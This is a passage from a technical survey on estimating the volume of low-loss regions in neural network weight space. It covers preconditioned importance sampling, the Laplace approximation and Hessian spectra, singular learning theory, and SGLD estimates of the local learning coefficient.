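In weight space, plain random directions usually fail these tests. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains why this happens in methods that use weighted samples to track a hidden state, such as the weather. When the log-weights are roughly Gaussian with a spread that grows as the square root of the dimension, the largest weight's share of the total tends to one unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) gives conditions under which this collapse occurs. For 1,000 directions in the evenly split ellipsoid, the largest weight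 is typically tens or hundreds of times the second largest, so the ESS is close to one. A better proposal would raise the ESS, but it could do so by fitting the directions already sampled while still missing longer ones.

### Stretching the directions

Scherlis and Belrose improve the proposal with a preconditioner P, a matrix with positive eigenvalues and a determinant of one. They draw a random unit vector u as before, compute v = Pu, and measure the radius along v̂ = v/|v|. The estimate becomes

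V ≈ ω_n · (1/k) · [r(v̂₁)^n/|v₁|^n + … + r(v̂_k)^n/|v_k|^n].

Directions that P stretches come up more often than under uniform sampling, by a factor of exactly |v|^n. Dividing by this factor, the usual importance-sampling correction, keeps the estimate unbiased. One can also think of P as a change of coordinates that makes the region rounder without changing its volume.

For an ellipsoid, the best preconditioner P stretches each axis in proportion to its half-width. In the evenly split example, it multiplies the long axes by √10 and the short ones by 1/√10. Every direction then gives r/|v| = √10, so a single sample returns the correct volume of 10^500 unit balls. For a quadratic cost with Hessian H, the best P is proportional to H^(−1/2).

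The full Hessian of a 31-million-weight network has about 10^15 entries, so large networks need a substitute that takes less computation and memory. One option is the diagonal of H, which holds the curvature along each weight, or an approximation to it called HesScale. Another is the "second moment" that the Adam optimiser already computes during training. This is a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and it tends to be large for weights along which the loss is steep. In each case, Scherlis and Belrose add a small constant ε to the denominator of the preconditioner so that it does not stretch nearly flat directions without limit.

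They compared all these options on the smallest of their three networks, a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, using 3,000 directions for each. The diagonal of the Hessian, HesScale and Adam's second moment all raised the estimate substantially and by similar amounts. Adam's first moment, its running average of the gradient, did less well. Even with a preconditioner, the largest sample almost determined the estimate.

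The full Hessian did barely better than no preconditioner. This surprised them, because the Hessian would be a perfect preconditioner if the region were an exact ellipsoid. They suggest that the directions that look flattest at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest. This is plausible, because a strong stretch along a slightly wrong direction pushes the samples into steep directions. But it doesn't explain why stretching only along individual weights works so much better.

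For the two larger networks, they used only Adam's second moment, with 1,000 directions. This raised the estimates for a 3.4-million-weight image classifier (a ConvNeXt variant) and for Pythia 31M. The new estimates were several standard deviations above most of the plain samples, so drawing more plain directions would probably not have matched them. The increase is also a lower bound on how far the plain estimates fell short. The preconditioner began to fail for Pythia when they raised the tolerance to 10 nats or more, and it failed at a lower tolerance for the image classifier. A larger ε partly restored it for Pythia. A likely reason for the failures is that gradients at the anchor provide little information about the shape of a region that extends far from it.

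In one of the plain estimates for the image classifier, a single outlying random direction dominated the average and raised it almost to the level of most preconditioned samples. Without that direction, the same experiment would have given a much smaller volume. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own measurements, where a small minimum can look larger than another because one random vector happens to align with a rare flat direction.

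### What the lower bound supports

An unbiased estimate that can never be negative is unlikely to be much too high. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it is at least c times the true volume is at most 1/c, because otherwise those cases alone would raise its average above the true volume. The chance of overestimating by m or more orders of magnitude is therefore at most 10^−m. For example, the chance of overestimating by 100 or more orders is at most 10^−100, and an error of 100 orders is negligible when the exponent is in the millions.

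The estimates therefore err almost entirely on the low side, so preconditioners are easy to compare because a larger estimate is more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose tuned ε by choosing the value that gave the largest estimate. Trying many settings weakens the guarantee only slightly, since testing 100 of them multiplies the chance of an overestimate of a given size by at most 100. However, the inequality covers only sampling error, not the error that arises if binary search finds a crossing beyond the true edge of the star domain.

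The safe reading of the Pythia figure is thus "at least one in 10^360,000,000". This is also a safe lower bound on the prior probability of the behaviour as a whole, because the star domain is only part of the region where networks behave this way. Such a bound can support a claim that a behaviour is common enough in weight space, but showing that a behaviour is rare requires an upper bound.

Scherlis and Belrose also interpret the negative logarithm of the probability as the amount of information in the network, so a lower bound on the probability gives an upper bound on the information. A probability of at least one in 10^360,000,000 means the network contains at most about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, and networks usually tolerate the rounding. Either the true probability is much higher than the estimate, or training has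 moved many weights far into the tail of the prior.

### Comparing two lower bounds

Most uses of local volume involve a comparison between two networks. Let A and B be the true volumes of two regions and a and b their estimates. Then

log A − log B = (log a − log b) + (gap of A − gap of B),

where each gap is the amount by which the log-estimate falls short. If a is larger than b, it follows that A is at least about a, but B could be larger still.

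A ball of radius 1.6 in 1,000 dimensions has a volume of about 10^204 unit balls, and an estimate from any single random direction is exact. The evenly split ellipsoid has a volume of 10^500 unit balls, but an estimate from 1,000 plain directions typically gives 10^178. The ball would therefore appear larger by 26 orders of magnitude, when the ellipsoid is actually larger by 296. Repeating the estimate with new directions would almost always give the same wrong ranking, even with a million directions.

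Similar networks may have similar gaps, which would cancel when their volumes are compared, and there is some evidence for this. During Pythia's training, the plain and preconditioned estimates followed parallel trends, so the part of the gap that Adam's second moment recovers stayed roughly constant. The image classifier trained on a poisoned loss had a smaller estimated volume than its ordinary counterpart, both with and without preconditioning. Fan and colleagues also found that digit classifiers trained on 60 examples had a larger minimum, average and maximum radius than those trained on 60,000, whichever loss threshold they used. In their spiral problem, however, the choice of threshold could change which loss minimum appeared larger.

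This evidence concerns the directions that the experiments reached, but the reply holds only if the unrecovered parts of the gaps also match very closely. For an ellipsoid, the gap from a typical plain direction is n/2 times the logarithm of the ratio between the geometric and harmonic means of the squared half-widths. In a network with 31 million weights, a 1 percent difference in that ratio changes the gap by about 67,000 orders of magnitude. Two networks that behave differently may well differ by that much. A researcher who expects one kind of network to be more fragile than another is already assuming that their regions have different shapes.

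Changing the proposal is a better test than drawing more directions from the same one. For digit classifiers, Fan and colleagues found that the largest radius shrank as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of −0.184 using 500 directions and −0.189 using 50. In those runs, they scaled each random direction by the size of the network's weights, layer by layer. Without the scaling, the exponent was −0.086. The radius still shrank with more training examples, but the measured differences in log-volume roughly halved. Some of this change may come from measuring distance differently rather than from sampling error, but in either case comparing 50 and 500 directions did not reveal it.

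A preconditioner can also make equal volumes look different by fitting one region better than another. Suppose two ellipsoids each have 500 half-widths of 1 and 500 of 10, but the long axes of one are the short axes of the other. A preconditioner fitted to the first gives its exact volume, 10^500 unit balls. Applied to the second, it stretches the wrong axes, and a typical single direction gives an estimate of about 10^−350 unit balls. Without the preconditioner, the typical estimate would be the same for both.

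Fitting a separate preconditioner to each network avoids this extreme case, but one may still fit better than the other. Adam's averages depend on the loss, the batch size and the recent course of training, which can all differ between an ordinary model and one that researchers have altered. The model whose averages happen to describe its region better would then have the higher lower bound.

Comparisons across architectures are even less reliable. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI measured local volumes around randomly initialised networks and did not find the expected decrease with extra layers and larger weights. Networks using the rectifier activation function had similar local volumes to those using GELU, a smooth variant, yet more of the GELU networks eventually learned to generalise on a modular addition task. The estimates cannot show whether local volume is simply a poor predictor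 of learning or whether differences in the gaps between the lower bounds and the true volumes hid a real relationship.

To rank two regions by size, a researcher needs either an upper bound on one or an estimate whose error is small for both. Thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics, might provide such an estimate because it moves from the prior to the region in many small steps instead of having to hit the region in a single draw.

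## Curvature and the Laplace approximation

Random directions rarely point along the long axes of a region. If the region is close to an ellipsoid, however, a researcher can calculate its volume from the Hessian without sampling. The Laplace approximation, which researchers often use to estimate the evidence for a neural network, uses this calculation. The flat directions contribute most of the volume, but in those directions the Hessian is hardest to measure and the ellipsoid is least likely to fit.

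### From a peak to a determinant

The posterior is the distribution over weights proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. Let θ* be the point where p(D | θ)π(θ) is highest, and let H be the Hessian of its negative logarithm there. The slope at θ* is zero, so for a small displacement δ

log p(D | θ* + δ)π(θ* + δ) ≈ log p(D | θ*)π(θ*) − ½ δᵀHδ.

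The evidence is the integral of the exponential of this expression. Along a principal direction with curvature λᵢ, the integral of exp(−½λᵢδᵢ²) is √(2π/λᵢ). Multiplying the factors for all d weights gives

log Z ≈ log p(D | θ*) + log π(θ*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H.

Training often stops before the weights reach a peak of the posterior. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, show that a remaining gradient g adds a term ½ gᵀH⁻¹g to the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood. They left this term out because it did not improve their results. This may be because including it amounts to moving the weights by a full Newton step, which tends to diverge.

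The same determinant gives the volume of the ellipsoids described earlier. If H is now the Hessian of the cost and ε the tolerance, then

log V = log ω_d + (d/2) log 2ε − ½ log det H,

where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball.

A single flat direction (a zero eigenvalue) makes the volume formula infinite, but a Gaussian prior keeps the evidence finite. A prior with mean zero and precision α (the inverse of its variance) adds α to every curvature, and its normalising constant contributes a factor of √α per direction. If the likelihood alone has curvature hᵢ along direction i, that direction multiplies the evidence by √(α/(α + hᵢ)). This factor is close to one for a flat direction and small for a steep one.

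### A few outliers and a bulk near zero

In early measurements on image classifiers, most eigenvalues clustered near zero, with a few large outliers. According to *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), the number of outliers often equals the number of classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern in full-size networks on several datasets and noted that some eigenvalues are negative.

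These measurements use the Lanczos algorithm, which starts from a random vector and, after m steps, approximates the whole spectrum with m points. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, ran ten steps on an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. *HessFormer* (2025) could not go beyond ten steps on a 70-billion-parameter model, because the algorithm's vectors stopped being perpendicular and spurious eigenvalues appeared. Ten points can locate the largest eigenvalues, but they give very little information about how billions of small ones are distributed near zero.

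In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran many more steps on a language model with 150 million non-embedding parameters and resolved the spectrum over six orders of magnitude. They often found a head of large eigenvalues followed by a tail that fell off as a power law. The size of the head depended on the vocabulary (8,192 tokens in their model), and the tail was the same for different batch sizes.

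A resolution of six orders of magnitude is excellent for studying how training behaves, but it may not be enough for estimating a volume. The log-determinant sums the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and the logarithm has no lower limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. Suppose a classifier with a million weights has 10 outliers, 99,990 moderate eigenvalues and 900,000 that are too small to distinguish from zero. Overestimating all ten outliers tenfold would lower the estimated volume by five orders of magnitude. If the small eigenvalues were 10^−9 instead of 10^−7, the region would be ten times as wide in 900,000 directions, making its volume 900,000 orders of magnitude larger.

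### Damping

To avoid dividing by zero, researchers often add a small constant γ, called damping, to every eigenvalue. In this classifier, damping of 10^−3 would give each near-zero direction a half-width of √(2ε/10^−3). Reducing the damping to 10^−5 would make each of these half-widths ten times as large and raise the estimated volume by 900,000 orders of magnitude, even though the network itself would not have changed.

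Adding γ to the eigenvalues is equivalent to adding ½γ|δ|² to the loss. The damped formula therefore measures the volume of weight settings that both have low loss and lie close to the anchor. Along the flat directions, where the region ends depends only on the γ the researcher chooses.

The evidence responds differently, because the prior precision α acts as the damping term. Lowering α from 10^−3 to 10^−5 leaves the factor for each flat direction close to one but divides the factor for each steep direction by ten. With 100,000 eigenvalues well above 10^−3, the evidence therefore falls by about 100,000 orders of magnitude. This is a real effect rather than an approximation error, since a different prior gives a different model. Even so, the evidence is very sensitive to a number that is often chosen for convenience.

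Damping does less harm in Scherlis and Belrose's preconditioners than in the Laplace formula, because their method uses importance weights that correct for a poorly chosen damping constant, and the Laplace formula has no such correction. Their best constants ranged from 0.1 for the full Hessian to 0.001 for Adam's averages.

### How far the quadratic has to hold

Even exact eigenvalues would not be enough to determine the volume, because the Laplace approximation also assumes that the cost stays quadratic out to the edge of the ellipsoid. With a tolerance of 0.01, a direction with curvature 10^−8 has a half-width of about 1,400, while individual weights in a trained network are usually smaller than one. The curvature at the anchor is unlikely to predict the cost that far away.

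Meterez and colleagues tested a quadratic approximation over shorter distances. They saved their model after every tenth of training. From each saved point, they replaced the loss with a quadratic fitted there and continued training on the quadratic. The quadratics fitted up to the halfway point predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10 percent for less than 2 percent of the training budget. The quadratic fitted at the 90 percent mark did so for a further 8 to 10 percent of the budget. This is good evidence that a quadratic describes late training, but a test based on the loss gives little information about directions in which the loss hardly changes.

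Negative eigenvalues cause a separate problem. The loss falls along their eigenvectors, so the low-loss region is not an ellipsoid and the determinant may not have a real logarithm. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-parameter model, though they call the result only indicative because they do not know what data the model was trained on. Replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the anchor avoids negative eigenvalues, because the divergence is smallest at the anchor, but it does not remove the flat directions.

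### A minimum where two valleys cross

The formula fails when the flat directions do not form a single straight valley, as in a model with two weights, a and b. The model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. If the inputs have a mean square of one, the mean squared error is K(a, b) = a²b². Every point on either axis is a minimum, so two flat valleys cross at the origin.

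On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, K is at most ε wherever |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, b can take any value up to 1 while a is below √ε, and any value up to √ε/a after that. The area of that quarter is √ε + √ε ln(1/√ε), and the four quarters together have area

A(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The Hessian at (a, 0) has eigenvalues 0 and 2a², so its determinant is zero. Both eigenvalues are zero at the origin. The Laplace formula therefore gives an infinite area at every minimum, although the whole square has an area of 4.

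Damping makes the estimate finite, but it is still wrong. At the origin, the damped region is a circle of area 2πε/γ. With γ = 10^−3 and ε = 10^−4, this area is 0.63, nearly three times the true value of 0.22. With the same γ and ε = 10^−8, it is 0.00006, about 65 times smaller than the true value of 0.0041. No fixed γ works for all tolerances, because the circle's area shrinks in proportion to ε, while the true area shrinks roughly in proportion to √ε.

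### Two penalties for complexity

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies the Laplace formula by assuming that every curvature grows in proportion to the number of examples n. The term −½ log det H then becomes a penalty of (d/2) log n. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, derived an expansion that also covers degenerate minima:

−log Z ≈ −log p(D | θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

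Here λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. A regular minimum has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. For a²b², λ = ½ gives the square root in the area formula and m = 2 gives the logarithm.

With a standard Gaussian prior on each weight and a likelihood of exp(−n·a²b²), the evidence Z is easy to compute numerically. The best fit has a likelihood of one, so −log Z is entirely the complexity penalty.

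| Penalty in nats | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Watanabe's two terms | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| BIC | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Laplace at the origin | 0 | 0 |

Watanabe's terms leave out a constant of about one nat but capture the growth with n. BIC's penalty is too large because it counts two fully determined weights. The Laplace approximation gives no penalty because the posterior peaks at the origin, where the data produce no curvature.

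*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* tests BIC in linear regressions with six weights, where the predictions depend on only r combinations of the weights. In theory, BIC's error in the log evidence changes by −(6 − r)/2 for each unit of log n. The measured slope was −2.50 for r = 1 and 0.07 for r = 6. In another experiment, two models described the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. Their exact log evidences were almost equal, at −297.53 and −297.76, but BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75.

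The paper attributes these errors to "Laplace/BIC", but only BIC makes them. In a linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is quadratic, so the Laplace formula with the full Hessian is exact however many directions are flat. The formula fails when valleys bend or cross. Neural networks have such valleys because the rescaling symmetry of rectifier units keeps a product of weights constant along a curve. Researchers try to estimate λ with Markov chain methods for networks where no one can derive it.

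### How much data the theorems require

Katsevich (2023), in *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, measured the approximation's error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Under her assumptions, the error is at most of order

c₃·d/√n + c₄·d²/n,

where c₃ and c₄ depend on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. If these constants stay moderate, the approximation is accurate when n is much larger than d². Most earlier results required n to be much larger than d³. For an idealised logistic regression, Katsevich proved that the error is also at least of order d/√n, so the requirement cannot be relaxed in general.

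Neural networks are very far from meeting the condition that the number of data points be much larger than d², where d is the number of weights. With a dataset of 50,000 images, only a network with far fewer than 224 weights would meet it. Meterez and colleagues trained a network with 168 million weights, including embeddings, on 3 billion tokens, but d² for that network is about 2.8 × 10^16.

Spokoiny, in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022), replaced d with an effective dimension that is smaller when a Gaussian prior constrains the weights more strongly. As Katsevich summarises the result, n must be much larger than the cube of this effective dimension for the approximation to be accurate. This condition could be easier to meet for a network whose prior determines most of its weight directions. But the theorem also requires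 a strongly convex function, with a single minimum and curvature bounded away from zero, and neural networks do not satisfy this requirement.

Katsevich's theorem likewise assumes a unique minimum and a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues. Neural networks violate the first assumption because permuting hidden units produces many equally good minima. Katsevich also notes that very small eigenvalues can inflate c₃ and c₄.

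An estimate of the log evidence may still be useful for a network that falls outside these theorems. The theorems concern the whole posterior distribution, for which an error of a factor of e^100 would be disastrous, but the same error would hardly change a log-volume. The theorems give no guarantee for networks, so the case for using the approximation has to come from experiments.

### What affordable Hessians leave out

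Researchers replace the full Hessian of a large network with a smaller approximation. Most start from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses it because the exact Hessian is often intractable and may not be positive definite.

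The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the Hessian term that contains the network's second derivatives, and *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* found that this term accounts for most of the energy in the bulk of the spectrum. The approximation therefore keeps the outliers but loses much of the bulk, which dominates the log-determinant. Its rank is also at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. With 50,000 images and ten classes, that limit is 500,000, so a network with a million weights has at least 500,000 directions in which the Gauss-Newton curvature is exactly zero.

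A diagonal approximation also drops every interaction between weights. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and their mixed second derivative is 0.999. The determinant is about 0.002, because changes in the two weights can almost cancel. The diagonal approximation gives 1, so it underestimates the area by a factor of 22. With 500,000 such pairs, the error would be about 675,000 orders of magnitude. The error is always an underestimate, because the determinant of a positive-definite matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries.

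Kronecker-factored approximations keep some interactions within each layer but none between layers. They represent each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10^12 numbers with two million. If the small matrices have eigenvalues wⱼ and qᵢ and the prior precision is α, the layer's determinant is the product of qᵢwⱼ + α over all i and j.

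A common shortcut adds √α to each small matrix instead, which gives (qᵢ + √α)(wⱼ + √α) and makes the curvature too large. Immer and colleagues measured the effect on a convolutional network trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. With the shortcut, the estimated log evidence fell from −0.967 to −4.232 per example, which lowers the evidence for all 50,000 training images by about 71,000 orders of magnitude. Part of the drop occurred because the network itself was worse. They used the estimate to tune the prior during training, and test accuracy also fell, from 80.5 to 76.4 percent.

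Granziol and Juarev tested whether interactions between layers are small enough to ignore. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, repeated this for each layer with the vector set to zero in all other layers, and compared that layer's part of the two results. For Qwen-0.6B, a small language model, the relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. For a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the values were 1.21 and 0.004.

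The Qwen result is strong evidence against ignoring the interactions. A random vector's components in different layers are independent, so a cosine of 0.31 should come with a relative error of about √(1 − 0.31²), or 0.95, which is almost exactly the measured value. The DeepSeek result does not fit this relation, under which the error should not average much above one. Numerical noise may explain part of the discrepancy. The test does not measure how large the resulting error in a log-determinant would be.

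Last-layer approximations treat every earlier layer as fixed. They can be useful for judging how uncertain a prediction is, but their volume estimates leave out the rest of the network. A final layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs, for example, has only 5,130 parameters.

### Choosing between trained networks

The evidence can still help choose an architecture without a validation set. Immer and colleagues trained about 40 networks per dataset, tuning each layer's prior precision during training, and ranked the networks by a diagonal Laplace estimate of the evidence. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 97 percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It was 69 percent on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They suggest this correlation was lower because the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

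This is a good result for such a crude approximation. But the CIFAR networks ranged in width from 2 to 64 and in depth from 1 to 110, so many comparisons were probably easy. Errors that are similar across networks also cancel when the networks are ranked.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) used the same set-up with 25 architectures but fixed the prior precision. The Laplace evidence correlated positively with test accuracy at a precision of 100, but the correlation was negative at 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although the test accuracies hardly changed. The factor √(α/(α + hᵢ)) may explain this. Lowering α from 100 to 0.001 reduces the log evidence by up to 5.8 nats for each steep direction, so the log evidence of a larger network with 1,000 more such directions falls by up to 5,800 nats more than that of a smaller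 one.

Tuning a separate precision for each layer made the correlation positive again. Tuning one precision for the whole network made it positive only when Lotfi and colleagues pooled two families of architecture, and it stayed negative among plain convolutional networks alone. The two papers are therefore compatible, but the method's success depends on a tuning step, and Lotfi and colleagues found no general rule for how many precisions to tune.

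Some of the disagreement between evidence and accuracy comes from the Laplace approximation. Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the data depend on sin(w) and the prior for w is uniform between −α and α. Widening the prior includes more equally good peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so it keeps falling as the prior widens.

Even when the evidence is calculated exactly, a high value means only that the prior was likely to produce the data, not that the trained network will predict new data well. In another example, the data were 100 points generated from a curve with nine frequencies. The log evidence was 53.8 for a model with three frequencies and 28.9 for one with nine, although the larger model contained the true curve and fitted it much better. The larger model's prior was too broad, so it gave little probability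 to the observed data.

Researchers still use the Laplace approximation. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* says that researchers commonly choose the prior precision by maximising the Laplace evidence. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) uses the evidence to compare architectures for medical forecasts. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls the approximation a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution". Such a local estimate is a reasonable basis for estimating uncertainty near a trained network, but a much weaker one for estimating the size of the region around it.

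Researchers have also tried to improve the calculation for networks with more weights than examples. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) builds on an "interpolating information criterion" designed for that case. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) computes exact log-determinants of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix indexed by examples and outputs instead of weights, for networks with several million parameters. For squared error, this matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix, up to a constant factor. An exact determinant removes the error from diagonal and Kronecker-factored approximations, but it doesn't measure how far the region extends along directions with zero eigenvalues.

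## Sampling the posterior with Markov chains

A Markov chain moves through weight space in small random steps and evaluates the loss as it goes, so unlike the Laplace approximation, it can follow low-loss valleys that bend or cross. Researchers use these chains to estimate averages over the posterior, including the learning coefficient, but they cannot calculate a volume directly from the samples.

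In a Markov chain, each point depends only on the one before it. Samplers choose the rule for moving so that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Averaging a quantity along the chain then estimates its posterior average. A chain has mixed when its position no longer depends on where it started. Before that, its samples may come only from the region near the starting point.

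### Two ways to move

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with added noise. In the version used to explore the region around an anchor w*, each step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient g of the average loss on a small random batch of examples.
2. Move the weights against the gradient and slightly back towards the anchor.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every weight.

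The update is

w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ·g + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·η,

where ε is the step size, n the number of training examples and η a vector of standard Gaussian numbers. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the data constrain the weights. A value of one gives the ordinary posterior, and smaller values flatten it. The constant γ sets the strength of a tether, a Gaussian prior centred on the anchor.

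Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes much longer to produce each sample but travels further.

1. Give the weights a random momentum.
2. Treat the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape and simulate a frictionless particle moving over it. Each small step of the simulation uses the gradient over the whole dataset.
3. Compare the particle's total energy with its energy at the start. If the energy has risen by Δ, accept the new position with probability e^(−Δ) and otherwise stay at the old one. If it has not risen, always accept.

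An exact simulation would conserve energy, so any change in energy is numerical error, which the last step corrects for. SGLD has no such correction, and its batches add further noise to the gradient. Scherlis and Belrose note that even with small steps, SGLD would take unrealistically long to sample a deep network's posterior.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use SGLD to estimate the exponent λ with which the volume around an anchor shrinks. Their estimator is

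λ̂ = nβ · [average of L(w) along the chain − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n,

where L is the average training loss. In practice, the average comes from the same batches that supply the gradients.

To see why this works, suppose the volume of weights with excess loss at most K is c·K^λ. Under the tempered posterior, the density of K is then proportional to K^(λ−1)·e^(−nβK). This distribution has mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

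The constant c cancels in this calculation, so the estimate contains no information about it. The ellipsoid with 500 half-widths of 1 and 500 of 10 has the same λ = 500 as a ball of radius one, although its volume is 10^500 times larger. A region with a larger exponent can also be larger in volume at any tolerance a researcher cares about. For example, if region A has λ = 500, region B has λ = 400, and A's constant is 10^500 times B's, then A is larger at every tolerance above 10^−5. At a tolerance of 0.01, A is 10^300 times larger.

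One advantage of the exponent over volume is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues proved. Rescaling a rectifier network therefore does not affect it. Estimates of the exponent can still change, because the tether depends on ordinary distance in weight space.

### How the settings change the answer

For a quadratic loss, the effect of each setting can be calculated exactly. After a long run with small steps, a direction with curvature h contributes

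½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. Steep directions contribute ½ each, and directions with nβh far below γ contribute almost nothing. With a million examples and γ = 1, the dividing line is a curvature of about 1.4 × 10^−5. The estimator therefore counts the directions steeper than a threshold, and a stronger tether raises the threshold.

Large steps push the estimate up. The contribution of a direction grows by a factor of 1/(1 − x/2), where x = (ε/2)(nβh + γ), and the chain diverges when x reaches 2. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, checked this effect on the loss u², for which λ is 0.5. The formula predicts estimates of 0.526 and 0.556 at two step sizes, and the measured values were 0.528 and 0.555.

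Short chains lower the estimate, because a direction needs about 1/x steps to reach its full spread. If x is 0.1 for the steepest direction, a direction with a millionth of that curvature needs about ten million steps, unless the tether dominates it. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. A direction that needs 100,000 steps has reached only 4 percent of its final contribution by step 2,000. Lau and colleagues warn that the estimate can be significantly too low if the loss is still rising along the chain, even slowly.

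They also recommend monitoring an acceptance rate like the one in HMC and keeping it between 0.9 and 0.95. They suggest increasing the step size when the rate is too low, but this appears to be backwards, because larger steps cause larger numerical errors and lower acceptance. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, saw HMC's acceptance rate fall from 72 to 12.5 percent as they raised the step size fiftyfold.

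Researchers tune these settings partly by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes sweeping over step size, nβ and γ and judging convergence mainly from plots of the loss. Settings that work for one network may fail for another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a calibrated estimate for a small network was 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings carried over from a network with a different activation function gave 157 ± 57. The estimate for a single block of the first network was 147, higher than the calibrated estimate for the whole network. In a quadratic region, a part cannot have a larger exponent than the whole, so at least one of these two numbers is probably wrong or reflects different settings.

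The tether is hardest to set in very large models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) measured the parts of each SGLD update separately. The loss gradient was typically a hundred-thousandth as long as the noise, and by the end of the chain the weights had typically moved by nearly five times their root-mean-square size. Limiting this movement to 5 percent of that size would take a γ of about 700,000, but the loss would then have a negligible effect and the chain would essentially sample from the distribution set by the tether.

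The loss may still have influenced the chain under the original settings. In a model with a billion weights, the noise along any one direction is about 1/32,000 of its total length, so the gradient could hold the chain back along a few very steep directions. The chain would diffuse freely in almost all other directions.

### Anchors that are not minima

The theory assumes that the anchor is a local minimum, but researchers often want to follow λ during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) applies the estimator throughout training and cites earlier work that found it reliable there.

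Cai's results give reason for caution. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, where γ is the strength of the tether to the anchor. The estimate is negative because the chain drifts from the anchor to points with lower loss, and a weaker tether makes it more negative.

Cai also trained five small digit classifiers and compared three choices for the loss to subtract: the loss at the checkpoint, the lowest loss along the chain, and the lowest loss along a chain started from the final network. After one pass through the data, the average estimates were −3,161, 235 and 4,323, respectively. Between epochs 40 and 100, the average rose from 253 to 373 with the first choice, but fell from 117 to 91 with the second and from 503 to 91 with the third. One could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same chains about whether the networks were becoming more complex.

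Multiplying the variance of the loss along the chain by (nβ)² gives another estimate of λ, which needs no reference loss. But batch noise adds to this variance and accounted for 77.5 percent of it at epoch 40. With the noise removed, the estimate rose over the remaining epochs instead of falling. The corrected estimate still depends on the strength of the tether, and Cai does not interpret it as a true learning coefficient.

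### Tests against known answers

Exact learning coefficients are known for few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, but a neural network has far more than two weights. The main large-scale test uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn and have no nonlinear units. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's weight space contains valleys that cross, and theorems give its exact learning coefficients.

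Lau and colleagues' estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights agreed well with the smallest exponent among all the minima, but that is only a lower bound on the exponent at the point they tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, instead constructed minima whose exponents they knew exactly. They tested five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, running each chain for 50,000 steps and discarding the first 90 percent.

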